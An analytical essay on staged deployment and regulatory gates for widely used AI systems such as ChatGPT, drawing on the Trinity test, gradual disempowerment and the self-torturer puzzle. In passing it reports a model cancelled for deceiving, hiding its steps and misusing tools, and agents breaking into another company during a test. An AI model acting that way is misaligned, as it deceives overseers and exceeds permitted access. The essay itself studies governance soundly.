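# Decision points and regulatory gates in the staged deployment of widely used AI systems

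## What decision points, stages and gates are

Staged deployment means releasing an AI system in steps. At each step the developer limits who can use the system or what it can do, and looks at the results before lifting the limit. At a regulatory gate, a law or an authority forbids the next step until the developer has met a stated condition. Both ideas assume that there are moments in a technology's spread when somebody can stop and choose. That is plainly true of some technologies, but much less clear for AI systems with hundreds of millions of users.

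### A bomb test and a chat assistant

The United States set off the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test, in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller had suggested that a nuclear explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. Carr (2021), in *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*, credits Hans Bethe and later Emil Konopinski with showing that it could not, because heated air would lose energy as radiation faster than nuclear reactions in it could supply more. Bethe said in a 1991 interview, recounted in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, that the physicists knew this before the test.

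Arthur Compton, who ran the atomic bomb project's laboratory in Chicago, reportedly set the limit at three chances in a million of destroying the world. Kent, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced that figure. He still takes the story as a sign that Compton thought a real risk of about that size was the most the war effort could justify. The number is doubtful, but the question was well suited to a decision because it concerned one event and one feared outcome, and physicists could work on the answer beforehand.

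On the night of the test, rain threatened to wash radioactive fallout onto the surrounding area. According to Carr, General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed its laboratory at Los Alamos, had three options. They could fire at 4:00 a.m. in the storm. They could postpone, and leave President Truman to open talks with Stalin without knowing whether he had the weapon. Or they could wait for the storm to pass and accept that more local people would be awake to see the flash. They waited, and at around 4:45 the test director, Kenneth Bainbridge, received a forecast that the weather at 5:30 would be "possible but not ideal". The leaders went ahead on that basis. Bainbridge unlocked the master switches, a colleague started a twenty-minute timing sequence, and an automatic timer took over for the last 45 seconds. From then on, short of a malfunction,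 only the chemist Donald Hornig could stop the test. He stood at a "knife switch" in case he was ordered to abort, but no order came.

ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat assistant, has had no such night. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published on the day of the company's developer conference in September, lists more than 20 major announcements and mentions "our collective 1.2B weekly users". Nobody decided to put an assistant in front of 1.2 billion people. The users arrived over almost four years, while OpenAI replaced the underlying models, added tools and let other companies connect their products. If long reliance on assistants slowly made people worse at checking what they read, it would be hard to identify the launch that caused it.

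The contrast is one of degree. Trinity was one step in a longer series, and the choice to bomb Hiroshima three weeks later was a separate one. OpenAI also faces sharp choices. According to Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026), the *Wall Street Journal* reported the day before the conference that OpenAI had cancelled the release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over deceptive behaviour. The Polish broadcaster TVN24, in *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, adds that the model strayed too often from its instructions, did not always disclose the steps it was taking, and sometimes used outside tools even where that was risky. Cancelling the release was a decision in the full sense, but it concerned one model, and the assistant kept growing.

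### How large "widely used" is

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a speech that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025 (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*). Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI’s value hits $500 billion* gives figures of 500 million at the end of March 2025 and 700 million that August. In September 2026 ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, roughly one in seven people on Earth. Weekly users grew fivefold between 2023 and March 2025 and 2.4-fold over the following eighteen months, but the later period added more people, 700 million in total or about nine million a week.

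These are OpenAI's own counts. TVN24 points out that OpenAI reports weekly users while its rivals report monthly ones. Google claims a billion people a month for its Gemini app, and Meta claimed more than a billion a month for its assistant in autumn 2025. These figures can't be used to rank the companies, because someone who opens an app once in a month appears in the monthly total but in only one of the weekly ones. Any rule based on size also needs to specify a period, so "exposure" here means the number of uses, or of people using a system, over a stated time.

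User counts also leave out much of the traffic that reaches OpenAI's models through other companies' software. Those companies connect through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. OpenAI measures this traffic in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. According to Willison's notes, Altman gave figures of 200 million tokens a minute in 2023 and 6 billion in October 2025. In a later post, OpenAI reported more than 15 billion a minute and more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users. API traffic had therefore grown about 75-fold, while the number of users had grown about ninefold. Part of the difference probably comes from longer tasks rather than more people.

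### Models, systems and the steps between them

A model consists of a very large set of numbers learned in training, called parameters or weights, and the structure that uses them. A system is a model plus everything around it in use, such as the interface, standing instructions, filters, memory, and the tools that let it search, run code or send messages. For example, GPT-6.1 Sol is a model and ChatGPT is a system. Thousands of systems can use the same model, and a system's model can change overnight while the system looks the same to its users.

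The distinction between a model and a system built on it matters because test results for one do not carry over cleanly to the other. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) observes that the capabilities of the most advanced systems depend on context, prompting, attached tools and the other software they interact with. A developer might find a model harmless when testing it without tools, but the same model would need a new assessment if it were connected to a user's mailbox and bank account.

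The life of such a system usually has eight steps. Developers skip some and repeat others many times, and most never take the last step with their best models.

| Step | Who decides | What they can still undo |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer's leadership, which commits the computing power | They can stop the run or delete the model. The money and time are gone. |
| Internal deployment | The developer alone | They can withdraw access. Code that the model has written for the company stays in use until someone removes it. |
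| Limited access | The developer, which picks the testers or customers | They can close a short list of known accounts. |
| General release | The developer's leadership | They can switch the service off or return to an older model, at a cost to everyone who relies on it. |
| Update | Managers and product teams at the developer | They can restore the previous version, as long as the company has kept it. |
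| New tools | The developer, and outside firms that write add-ons | They can disable the tool. Messages sent and purchases made stand. |
| Building into other products | The other company, on the developer's terms | The developer can cut the connection. The other company then has to find a substitute. |
| Publication of the weights | The developer | Almost nothing, once other people hold copies. |

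Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that made it, before or without any outside release. Outsiders know less about this step than any other. Ziosi and colleagues note that companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that although companies have become more open about external releases, far less is known about how they decide on internal ones. They also cite researchers who suspect that many companies have no real procedure for these decisions. If that is right, a model may be doing consequential work before anyone formally decides whether to use it.

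General release, the opening of a system to anyone who signs up or pays, looks most like the Trinity test because it has a date and someone has to approve it. The updates that follow are much less distinct. The Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny reported in *20 novinek od OpenAI* (2026) that the new version of GPT Sol shown at the September conference came only a week after its predecessor. A month-long assessment cannot finish between updates that close together.

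New tools can change a system more than a new model does. *Vibe Check* (Shipper, 2026) describes several September launches, including "dots", agents inside ChatGPT that keep their context and keep working over time, and "plugin extensions", full applications by outside developers that ChatGPT can recommend during a conversation. ChatGPT can now carry on with a task instead of stopping after it answers a question, and some of what it offers depends on firms that had no part in training the model.

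The developer has even less control when another company builds the assistant into its own product. ChatGPT works inside Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, and Shipper reports that subscribers can now use their ChatGPT allowance in the apps of about 15 partners. OpenAI can end such an arrangement, but the partner decides where the assistant appears in its product and what people use it for.

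Publishing a model's weights is the clearest case of an irreversible commitment, a step after which an option is lost or impractical to recover. Anyone who downloads the weights can run, alter and share them, and deleting the original does not remove those copies. A developer can still technically recall a service that runs on its own computers. Ziosi and colleagues include halting deployment and recalling released models among the things a developer should do when further safeguards fail to reduce a risk to an acceptable level. With a billion users, the obstacle to recall is the disruption it would cause, which grows with every month of use.

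### The terms, applied to one assistant

A *decision point* is a moment when an identifiable person or body can still choose between courses that lead to different outcomes, and knows enough to choose. The planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra qualifies because OpenAI could hold the model back and had seen how it behaved. The week in which ChatGPT passed a billion users was not a decision point, because although OpenAI could in principle have closed sign-ups, nothing that week prompted anyone to consider it. ChatGPT's first launch was not one either, because although OpenAI chose to launch, nobody could then know what a billion users would do with the product.

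A *checkpoint* is a fixed place in a process at which an assessment is due. The place may already exist in the process, as when a company tests each model before launch, or a rule may create it. A checkpoint need not stop the process, so a developer could receive an alarming report and still ship the update the next day.

A *gate* is a checkpoint that bars the next step until a stated test is passed. Some developers have set gates for themselves, and because they write the tests, they can also change them. Ziosi and colleagues describe companies that treat certain dangerous capabilities as "tripwires" that lead to outcomes such as withholding a release or stopping development. Other companies require specific safety and security measures when a system reaches such a capability.

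The *trigger* is the observable event or quantity that makes a checkpoint due, such as a number of users or an amount of computing power used in training. A good trigger leaves little room for dispute. The doctors at the Trinity nuclear test used a trigger for a different purpose when they set a peak radiation reading of 15 roentgens an hour as the threshold for evacuating nearby towns. They agreed on it two days before the explosion, so there were no readings yet that anyone could try to explain away.

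A *stage* is a period in which somebody enforces a stated limit on a system's reach or powers. OpenAI announced ChatGPT's 100, 500 and 800 million users after reaching them, so these figures are milestones rather than enforced limits. The rehearsal for the Trinity atomic bomb test was closer to a stage. In May 1945, the team blew up about 100 tons of TNT containing radioactive material, roughly a two-hundredth of the bomb's yield, which is still officially 21 kilotons. Carr reports that this let them calibrate their instruments and study how the debris spread. It could not show them whether the bomb would work, and a small stage of an AI deployment similarly leaves some questions about the full system unanswered.

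A gate's *default* is whether the system waits or proceeds when the evidence is missing or unclear. Nobody had written down a default for the Trinity nuclear test, but Groves had ordered the test for 16 July 1945, and a forecast of "possible but not ideal" was enough to go ahead. If nobody sets a default beforehand, people facing a deadline will usually proceed.

Suppose a regulator forbids any chat assistant to serve more than 500 million people a week until an independent assessor has studied how heavy use affects them and the results meet a published standard. The approach to 500 million is the trigger. The study makes that point a checkpoint, and the ban on further growth makes it a gate. The time spent under the limit is a stage. If the study is inconclusive, the default determines whether sign-ups stay closed. ChatGPT passed 500 million weekly users in early 2025 without anyone making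 a particular choice about it. The rule would make that number a decision point, provided that the study can provide enough information for the regulator to choose well.

That is a large proviso. The long-term risks from AI may not have moments of decision at all. Some writers expect a decisive risk, a catastrophe caused by one overwhelming event, which would be closer to the fear about the atmosphere. Others expect an accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms add up and reinforce each other, and a good moment to stop may be hard to find even in hindsight. It is also unclear how to stage the growth of a system that gains users, tools and business partners all at once. If a developer's own process offers no place to stop, a regulator may not be able to create a checkpoint there, or to enforce it on a product that changes every week.

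## Working out whether a risk has a moment of decision

Before a regulator can set a gate for a risk, someone has to establish whether the risk involves a choice that anyone actually faces. Four questions help to settle this.

1. Is there an identifiable decider, a person or body that could refuse and make the refusal stick?
2. Does that decider give up an option at that moment? If the same options will be open next month at the same cost, the choice can wait.
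3. Does the decider know enough by then to prefer one course to another? This takes less than certainty.
4. Would another choice change the outcome? If a rival would do the same thing a week later, a refusal may change very little.

A moment that meets all four criteria is a full decision point. If it falls short, the remedy depends on the reason. If nobody makes the decision, a law can assign it to someone. If the decider knows too little, research or delay may help. If one decider's refusal would change nothing, several have to act together, which is usually the hardest remedy to arrange.

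The answers also depend on which danger you mean. If it is the fear that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, the morning of the Trinity test easily qualifies as a moment of decision. Groves could have called the test off, firing was irreversible, the physicists had done their calculations, and not firing would have removed the danger. If the danger is the nuclear arms race, the same morning fails on the last question, because postponing the test by a week would hardly have prevented the arms race.

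### Four cases

Suppose a developer learns from tests, shortly before general release, that its new model can find and exploit flaws in other people's software. The company's leaders decide whether to release it, knowing roughly what it can do. If they release it, they can still close the service later, but they can't undo attacks that have already happened.

It is harder to say whether holding the model back would change much. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan estimate that publicly available models trail the most capable ones by a few months at most. On that estimate, withholding a model gives defenders only months to prepare, and the value of the delay depends on how they use it. Kapoor and Narayanan worry most about schools, hospitals, power grids and small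 government agencies. They note that automated tools for finding software flaws have outperformed human experts for years and are free to anyone, and that defenders benefited because they had deeper access to their own systems. Even so, they concede that in a period of the early internet, fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. With biological attacks, the developer is not the only one who can decide to intervene, because an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. A firm that sells synthetic DNA, for example, can refuse an order.

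Publishing a model's weights is easier to judge because it is irreversible and the developer does it on a particular day. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts nuclear fission, which requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, with AI models, which spread easily once somebody releases the weights. The paper's examples of "one-way doors" in AI include runaway automation and autonomous agents that act without regard for human aims. Publication fits the phrase much better, since nobody chooses those outcomes on a given date. Two of the four answers remain partly open. The developer can test the model as it stands, but not every altered version that others will make of it. And a refusal matters most for the first model at a given level of ability, and far less for the fifth, when people already have copies of the other four.

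An agent, meaning a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, can do harm before anyone considers releasing it. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. A gate at general release comes too late to prevent this kind of harm. The decision point is earlier, when someone starts the run or gives the agent a route to the internet. Using a sealed network or granting fewer permissions at that point would often prevent the harm. But developers run tests to discover what an agent will do, so they have to choose the precautions before they have the results. They can also miss the decision point, because a company that starts many runs will come to treat each one as routine.

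The remaining case is a slow loss of human influence through wide use. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how firms, governments and individuals could hand one task after another to AI systems until people no longer steer the institutions they live under. Nobody has the power to approve or refuse that process as a whole. A firm that automates its accounts department gives up little and doesn't know how much it is adding to the overall loss, and if it declined, its competitors would go ahead anyway. Some steps within the process come closer to having a moment of decision. A government that replaced its police officers with machines, for example, would be making that decision on a particular date and would struggle to reverse it.

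| Case, and the moment tested | Identifiable decider? | Option given up? | Enough knowledge? | Would another choice change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model that can help attackers, at general release | Yes, the developer | Partly. The service can close, but past attacks stand. | Mostly. Tests show the ability better than the eventual harm. | Partly. A refusal buys months. |
| Publication of weights | Yes, the developer | Yes, for good | Partly. Nobody can test every later alteration. | Yes for the first model at its level, less for later ones |
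| An agent in training or testing, at the start of the run | Yes, though the person may not see it as a decision | Partly. The run can stop, but its effects outside remain. | Little | Usually yes |
| Slow loss of human influence, at any ordinary step | No, for the process as a whole | Very little at each step | No | No, for one actor alone |

A release gate therefore suits the first row, and publishing model weights is even better suited to one. The last row is the difficult one, and writers on AI risk disagree about whether it describes a catastrophe.

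### A catastrophe can have a date when the decision has none

An existential catastrophe ends in human extinction or in a decline from which humanity could never recover. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who uses "catastrophe" for a single decisive event rather than several events that are bad in sum. For Ord, a true existential catastrophe must by its nature be "the decisive moment of human history".

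An existential risk need not have a moment of decision like the Trinity nuclear test. Ord is describing a decisive event, which can happen without anybody making a decision, as an asteroid impact would. In a passage that Kasirzadeh cites, he also contrasts nuclear weapons, which a handful of powerful actors control, with climate change, which adds up small effects from everyone's choices.

Kasirzadeh applies that contrast to AI. On the decisive hypothesis, the danger is an abrupt event caused by one superintelligence, a system that surpasses human abilities. The disruption reaches every part of society, and nothing slows it down. On the accumulative hypothesis, many AI systems cause smaller disruptions in different places. These interact and wear down society's ability to recover, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

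She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In the scenario, fabricated media have made reasoned public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs, and criminals use household devices as entry points. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Already unstable markets collapse, and people who no longer trust what they see or hear cannot coordinate a recovery. Governments are too busy with domestic crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

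The collapse in this story happens on the day of the attack. Grid operators and ministers would have many decisions to make that day, but they could no longer prevent the collapse, because the preceding years had used up society's reserves. The choices that could have helped came earlier, when each harm still looked manageable.

The scenario is a thought experiment, and its numbers are not forecasts. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local crisis that rapidly became global. The pandemic did show how quickly a shock can spread, but societies recovered from it, and her hypothesis requires a collapse with no recovery. She also leaves open where the critical thresholds lie. Without knowing them, a regulator can't tell when to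 trigger a checkpoint, even with good indicators of slow harm.

She proposes governing decisive risks through central control, along the lines of nuclear non-proliferation. For accumulative risks, she proposes a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share data, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system.

### How people could lose influence without a takeover

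Kasirzadeh's scenario still ends in a sudden catastrophe, but the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe need not. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because of voting and consumer choice, but mainly because these systems have needed human work and thought to run. If that need disappears, they expect much of the pressure to look after people to disappear too.

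People earn money by working, and their spending guides what businesses produce. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60 percent for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to break this loop. A firm that insists on close human oversight falls behind a rival whose machines decide faster and better. Investors favour AI workers, which they can copy for the price of the computing power. People stop training for jobs they expect to lose, which gives employers another reason to automate. As wages fall, households can buy less, and businesses increasingly serve other automated businesses.

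In what the paper calls relative disempowerment, people would live comfortably on investments or state payments but no longer influence the economy's direction. In absolute disempowerment, which is more severe, they would struggle to get necessities because AI-run businesses would outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. The economy could be growing fast in both cases.

Ideas have needed people to carry them, which has been a crude safeguard for culture because a way of life that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems can now write stories, pass on ideas and keep people company, and in time they may form much of the audience too. Harmful ideas could then survive without healthy people to carry them. The paper's small early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations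 with it and newspapers covered it, and those texts entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator needs a security force, and its members might refuse to shoot. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future AI-powered state with rentier states, which live on income from sources such as oil and can more easily ignore their citizens. If most tax came from AI profits and machines did the policing, governments would have less reason to make concessions and less to fear from a revolt. Laws that AI systems draft and interpret might also become too complicated for citizens to use without AI help.

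Kulveit and colleagues argue that the channels through which a healthy state could correct a bad economy, or a healthy culture a bad state, can carry harmful influence just as well. Companies that grow rich from automation can spend the money on lobbying and on changing public opinion. Remedies can also cause harm. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, it repairs household budgets but leaves citizens dependent on a state that no longer needs them. All of this could happen without a conspiracy, and with every AI system doing what its owner asked.

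That makes the thesis hard to dismiss, but it depends on AI replacing people across nearly all mental work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people moved to others, which is how labour's share of income held up for so long. Norway also weakens the comparison with oil states, since it was an established democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Institutions built while citizens still had leverage can apparently outlast a windfall, although none have been tested by the loss of most paid work.

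Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse and almost none that counteracts the harm. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Unions in the creative industries have gone on strike over AI. Jedlička adds that the workers now under threat are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. If he is right, strikes, elections and new laws would interrupt the slow decline, and each would force somebody to decide.

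Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they expect an AI-equipped state to predict unrest and shut it down. Jedlička thinks they dismiss conflict too readily, though he grants that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The timing of resistance matters a great deal, because a strike works only while the employer still needs the strikers.

### Many chances to intervene, or one early one

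Narayanan and Kapoor think there will be time to make decisions about AI. Their essay "AI as Normal Technology" likens AI to electricity, computing and the internet, which took decades to spread through the economy. Their follow-up, *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), describes what slows such technologies down. Companies have to develop useful products, train staff and reorganise work, and governments have to adapt the law. Each step gives someone an opportunity to set conditions.

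Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish what a system can do (capability) from what people let it do (power). A model might know enough medicine to design an experiment on patients, but it cannot carry one out unless hospitals and regulators let it. They therefore reject the idea of a critical point in AI development after which humans can no longer stay in control. They call nuclear weapons an "anti-analogy" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI with broadly human-level abilities. A nuclear explosion was unmistakable and had immediate effects, whereas a company could announce AGI without much changing right away.

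Jedlička makes a similar point with an image from the historian Roland's *War and Technology*, in which an invention opens a door and people then decide whether to go through it. People therefore have one choice at invention and another at use, and each new user faces the second.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI systems which improve their own successors could produce sudden effects, and they want early warning of that. In their essay for the Knight Institute, they add that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to their original essay, grants that effects may arrive gradually "at first" but denies that this makes AI ordinary.

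Chatbot use has spread in years rather than decades, with ChatGPT reaching its present size in under four. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly answer that using a chatbot is different from rebuilding a business around it, but use alone is enough to cause some harms, such as a decline in how often people check what they read.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has argued that the point of no return, after which nobody can prevent the outcome, may come well before visible harm. A patient can likewise feel well on the last day when an operation would have worked. People might lose the ability to change course on AI because too many firms and voters depend on it, or because rivals already have copies of it. Prices, employment and daily life could still look normal at the time. Kulveit and colleagues, for example, describe an economy whose growth masks the shift in who controls it.

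If Kokotajlo is right, a rule that waits for proof of serious harm may be useless. But nobody can observe a point of no return directly, so a person who believes it is near can call for a halt at any time on much the same evidence. The argument becomes useful to a regulator when the person making it names a specific, testable ability that people stand to lose, such as the ability to run a hospital for a week without its AI system.

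Both views could be partly true. There may be many occasions to intervene, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but intervening may be harder on each occasion than on the one before. The dispute would then be about how quickly it gets harder, which nobody has measured so far.

### The argument that there is no decision point

For a chat assistant with a billion users, the case against looking for a decision point runs as follows.

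1. Growth is continuous, so it contains no natural place to stop.
2. Each increment is negligible, so nobody has a reason to refuse the next one.
3. The choices are spread over many actors, so nobody controls the total.
4. Therefore there is no moment at which an identifiable person or body could change the outcome by choosing differently.

A risk that comes from a model's new abilities usually has a moment of decision, because releases are discrete events. OpenAI could cancel GPT-6.1 Astra because there was a release to cancel. A deal to build ChatGPT into another company's products also has a signing date. But the number of users keeps rising between releases, in ChatGPT's case by about nine million a week. A harm that depends on the number of users, or on how long they have relied on the product, may not correspond to any release.

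Even if each increment is negligible, the increments add up. In the philosophical puzzle of the self-torturer, a person accepts a long series of imperceptible increases in pain and ends in agony. Thresholds further weaken the claim that each increment is negligible. Kasirzadeh's account includes tipping points, at which one more small disturbance sets off a large change, as when a glass breaks under slowly rising pressure.

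As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose there is one chance in a thousand that a catastrophic threshold lies somewhere within an assistant's next billion users, and that it is equally likely to lie anywhere in that range. A week's growth of nine million users covers 0.9 percent of the range, so the chance of crossing the threshold that week is 0.001 × 0.009, or nine in a million. That is three times the limit that Compton reportedly set for the atomic bomb. After about 111 such weeks, a little over two years, the cumulative chance reaches the full one in a thousand. Someone who thinks the threshold is a hundred times less likely will get figures a hundred times smaller, and nobody can estimate that likelihood with much confidence. Even so, calling the risk negligible requires an argument beyond the smallness of each step.

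The strongest objection to the point about many actors is that few companies make the leading models. Jedlička writes that the seven largest US technology companies and a handful of others control leading AI research. Their leaders could meet in one room. Governments can also act within their own borders, and he expects the European Union, China and the United States to take different paths because their institutions differ. A refusal by the European Union could change what happens to Europeans even if it changed nothing in California.

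Competition, however, limits what any one developer can achieve alone. A developer that stopped growing would mostly send users to its rivals. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AGI is not a milestone*, doubt that anyone can keep the know-how within a small group, since hundreds of thousands of specialists work in the field. Developers also don't control use, because millions of employers, teachers and parents decide how far to rely on an assistant, and most will never think of it as a decision about society.

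The supply of leading models is therefore concentrated and their use is dispersed. That defeats the argument as a general claim, because a few developers acting together, or a government with power over all of them, could change the outcome. The argument still supports the narrower conclusion that no single developer's ordinary process is likely to produce a moment when the whole accumulated risk comes up for decision. This leaves open whether a rule could create such a moment, because all three premises describe what happens when nobody intervenes.

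### Collingridge's dilemma

Even with a decider in place, the decision may come too early or too late. Early in a technology's life, people can change it cheaply but do not yet know its effects. By the time they know the effects, the technology is so embedded that changing it is slow and expensive. This is called Collingridge's dilemma, after David Collingridge, a British scholar who studied the control of technology. Of the four questions, it bears on the ones about what the decider knows and which options remain.

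ChatGPT fits the pattern closely. In 2023 OpenAI could have redesigned the assistant with limited disruption, but nobody had used it long enough to show the effects of years of daily reliance. There is much more to study now, but a redesign would be more disruptive because companies have built products on OpenAI's models and people have organised their work around the assistant.

Jedlička attributes this kind of lock-in to sunk costs, working routines and the advantage of using what everyone else uses. Quality may have little to do with it. His example is railway gauge, the width between the rails. British companies fought over rival gauges until Parliament settled the dispute with the Gauge Act of 1846. The United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges before the Civil War, and the Union's victory helped one of them become the standard. He expects early choices in AI about training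 data, company rules and whether to publish weights to have lasting effects on later systems. The railway example is more hopeful than the dilemma suggests, since Parliament did intervene after the companies had laid their tracks. However, the problem was visible, and Parliament could see what a solution would look like.

Better testing before launch would only partly ease the dilemma. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a system's effects depend on how people later choose to use it, some of the necessary knowledge doesn't exist on launch day. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they warn against "the false comfort of prediction" and recommend resilience, the ability to absorb harm and adapt to it, for both diffuse and catastrophic risks. The aim is to keep changes feasible even when knowledge comes late. This is harder when the harm itself weakens the ability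 to respond, which is what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

Acting early can also be a mistake. The US government once restricted the export of encryption software and proposed guaranteed government access to private communications, because it feared that criminals would use encryption to hide. Courts and later administrations undid these restrictions, and encryption later made online banking and shopping possible. Kapoor and Narayanan use the episode to argue that restrictions based on anticipated harm need a stronger justification than those based on demonstrated harm. The officials who wanted early control did not know which effects would matter most, as the dilemma predicts.

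There may still be a period when people know enough to choose and acting is still practical. Whether there is depends on how quickly evidence arrives compared with how quickly the technology spreads. Chat assistants have spread faster than evidence about their effects has arrived. If researchers had begun a study of how four years of regular use affects people on the day ChatGPT launched, it would only now be nearing its end.

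## Placing a checkpoint where the process offers none

If use of a system grows without ever prompting a decision about the accumulated risk, someone can set a point in advance at which a decision is required. The choice of point will look arbitrary, because the weeks before and after it will be almost identical. This difficulty is much older than chat assistants. Philosophers have studied it through a thought experiment about pain, and American judges faced it in lawsuits over reactors and coal.

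### The self-torturer

In *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990), the philosopher Warren Quinn imagines a man who wears a device that passes electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week he may stay where he is or go up by one setting, and he receives $10,000 for each increase. He may never go back down. Before deciding each week, he can try out other settings, so he knows what the higher ones feel like.

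He can't feel any difference between one setting and the next, so every week the money looks worth taking. If he always takes it, he reaches the top setting after 1,000 weeks, a little over 19 years. He then has $10 million and would gladly give it all back to be free of the pain.

It is hard to say where he went wrong, because each week he compared two options and took the one he had good reason to prefer. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, gives an everyday version in which one doughnut on the way to the train makes practically no difference to his weight or bank account, however many he has already eaten.

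A natural reply is that some steps must be worse than they feel. If the whole series does more harm than $10 million can make up for, and the harm adds up, then the average step does more than $10,000 worth of harm. *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (Tenenbaum and Raffman, 2012) discusses a careful version of this reply by Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy. Suppose the wearer tries the settings many times in different orders and describes the pain each time. She might call one setting "slightly painful" 96.3 percent of the time and the next one up 96 percent. She could find this difference in the record even though she would never notice it by comparing the two settings directly.

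The developer of a widely used assistant is in a similar position, since it can compare millions of people and find effects that no single user would notice. These comparisons reveal only effects that somebody measures and that appear before the next step. Tenenbaum and Raffman also doubt that statistics remove the puzzle. They describe a smoker for whom each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. Even with perfect statistics, the smoker has exactly as much reason to smoke the next cigarette as the last. On the standard theory of rational choice, a smoker with stable preferences should therefore smoke every time or never, yet it seems sensible to smoke a few cigarettes and then quit.

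Quinn's solution is to choose a stopping point before starting and keep to it. Nobody can say which setting is best, so the man may have to pick one more or less at random from an acceptable range. Suppose he picks 300. When he gets there, he will notice that 301 feels the same and pays another $10,000. But he knew that when he made the plan, and Quinn holds that a reasonable plan still binds him unless he learns something it didn't anticipate.

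Tenenbaum and Raffman ask what is wrong with someone who plans to stop at 25 and stops at 26 instead. She has more money, and she can't tell the pain from the pain she had planned to accept. They see her as pursuing two "vague projects", making enough money and living a life relatively free of pain. A vague project takes many actions, none of which is necessary by itself. Someone writing a book has to spend many afternoons on it but could skip any one of them. Such a project requires her to do enough overall, and it permits her to turn down a gain at some moments for its sake. Going all the way to 1,000 is then what they call "top-down irrationality", in which the pattern is irrational although no single step is.

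In *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, Elson replies that their argument fails both for most vague projects and for the self-torturer. The sorites is the ancient paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. The dispute is about whether the standard theory of rational choice needs revising. A regulator can leave it open, because either way the practical advice is to stop somewhere in the acceptable range and not to expect a uniquely correct place.

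White points out that a man who drifts up to 1,000 without ever making a plan has broken no plan, yet has clearly gone wrong. White would judge him by the plans that would have been reasonable to adopt at the outset. By that standard, a developer that never set itself a limit could not defend years of unexamined growth by saying it had kept all its promises.

Tenenbaum and Raffman's tolerance for moving from 25 to 26 suits one person making private choices much better than it suits a regulator. A regulator that gives way at 25 shows every company that the number is negotiable, and the same request will be just as reasonable at 26. The self-torturer also feels his own pain, whereas a developer earns money from each additional user while users and other people bear much of any harm. The developer therefore has a weaker reason than the self-torturer to keep to its own plan.

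### The railway that nobody voted to close

The self-torturer could add up his own choices, but when the choices belong to thousands of people, there may be no one who can add them up. The economist Alfred Kahn called this "the tyranny of small decisions" in a 1966 essay of that name.

Kahn's example was the end of passenger trains to Ithaca, in New York State. Travellers mostly went by car, bus or plane when the weather was good, and the railway could not cover its costs from the journeys that remained. Each traveller made a sensible choice about one trip. Together, these choices ended the only service people could rely on in bad weather, although nobody had asked the travellers whether they wanted to lose it. Kahn thought he would have paid something every year just to keep the trains available.

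Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) quotes the argument that if a hundred consumers each choose x, and the market turns those choices into a large decision X, they would not necessarily have voted for X. According to a summary by Living Economics, the solution is to offer people the alternatives in one big bundle. Only a government can put such a choice to voters, and it often doesn't because it lacks foresight or is influenced by special interests.

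A checkpoint on an AI assistant's growth would require someone to consider whether hundreds of millions of people should depend on one product for a given purpose. Users don't consider this when they type a question, but their individual choices still show what they prefer. In Kahn's example, Ithaca's travellers did prefer their cars on most days, and a vote to keep trains that few people rode would have left someone else to pay for them. A regulator that wants to override many individual choices therefore needs to identify a loss that those choices don't account for. In Ithaca, that was the loss of the train as a fallback. For AI, it might be the loss of a hospital's ability to run without its assistant.

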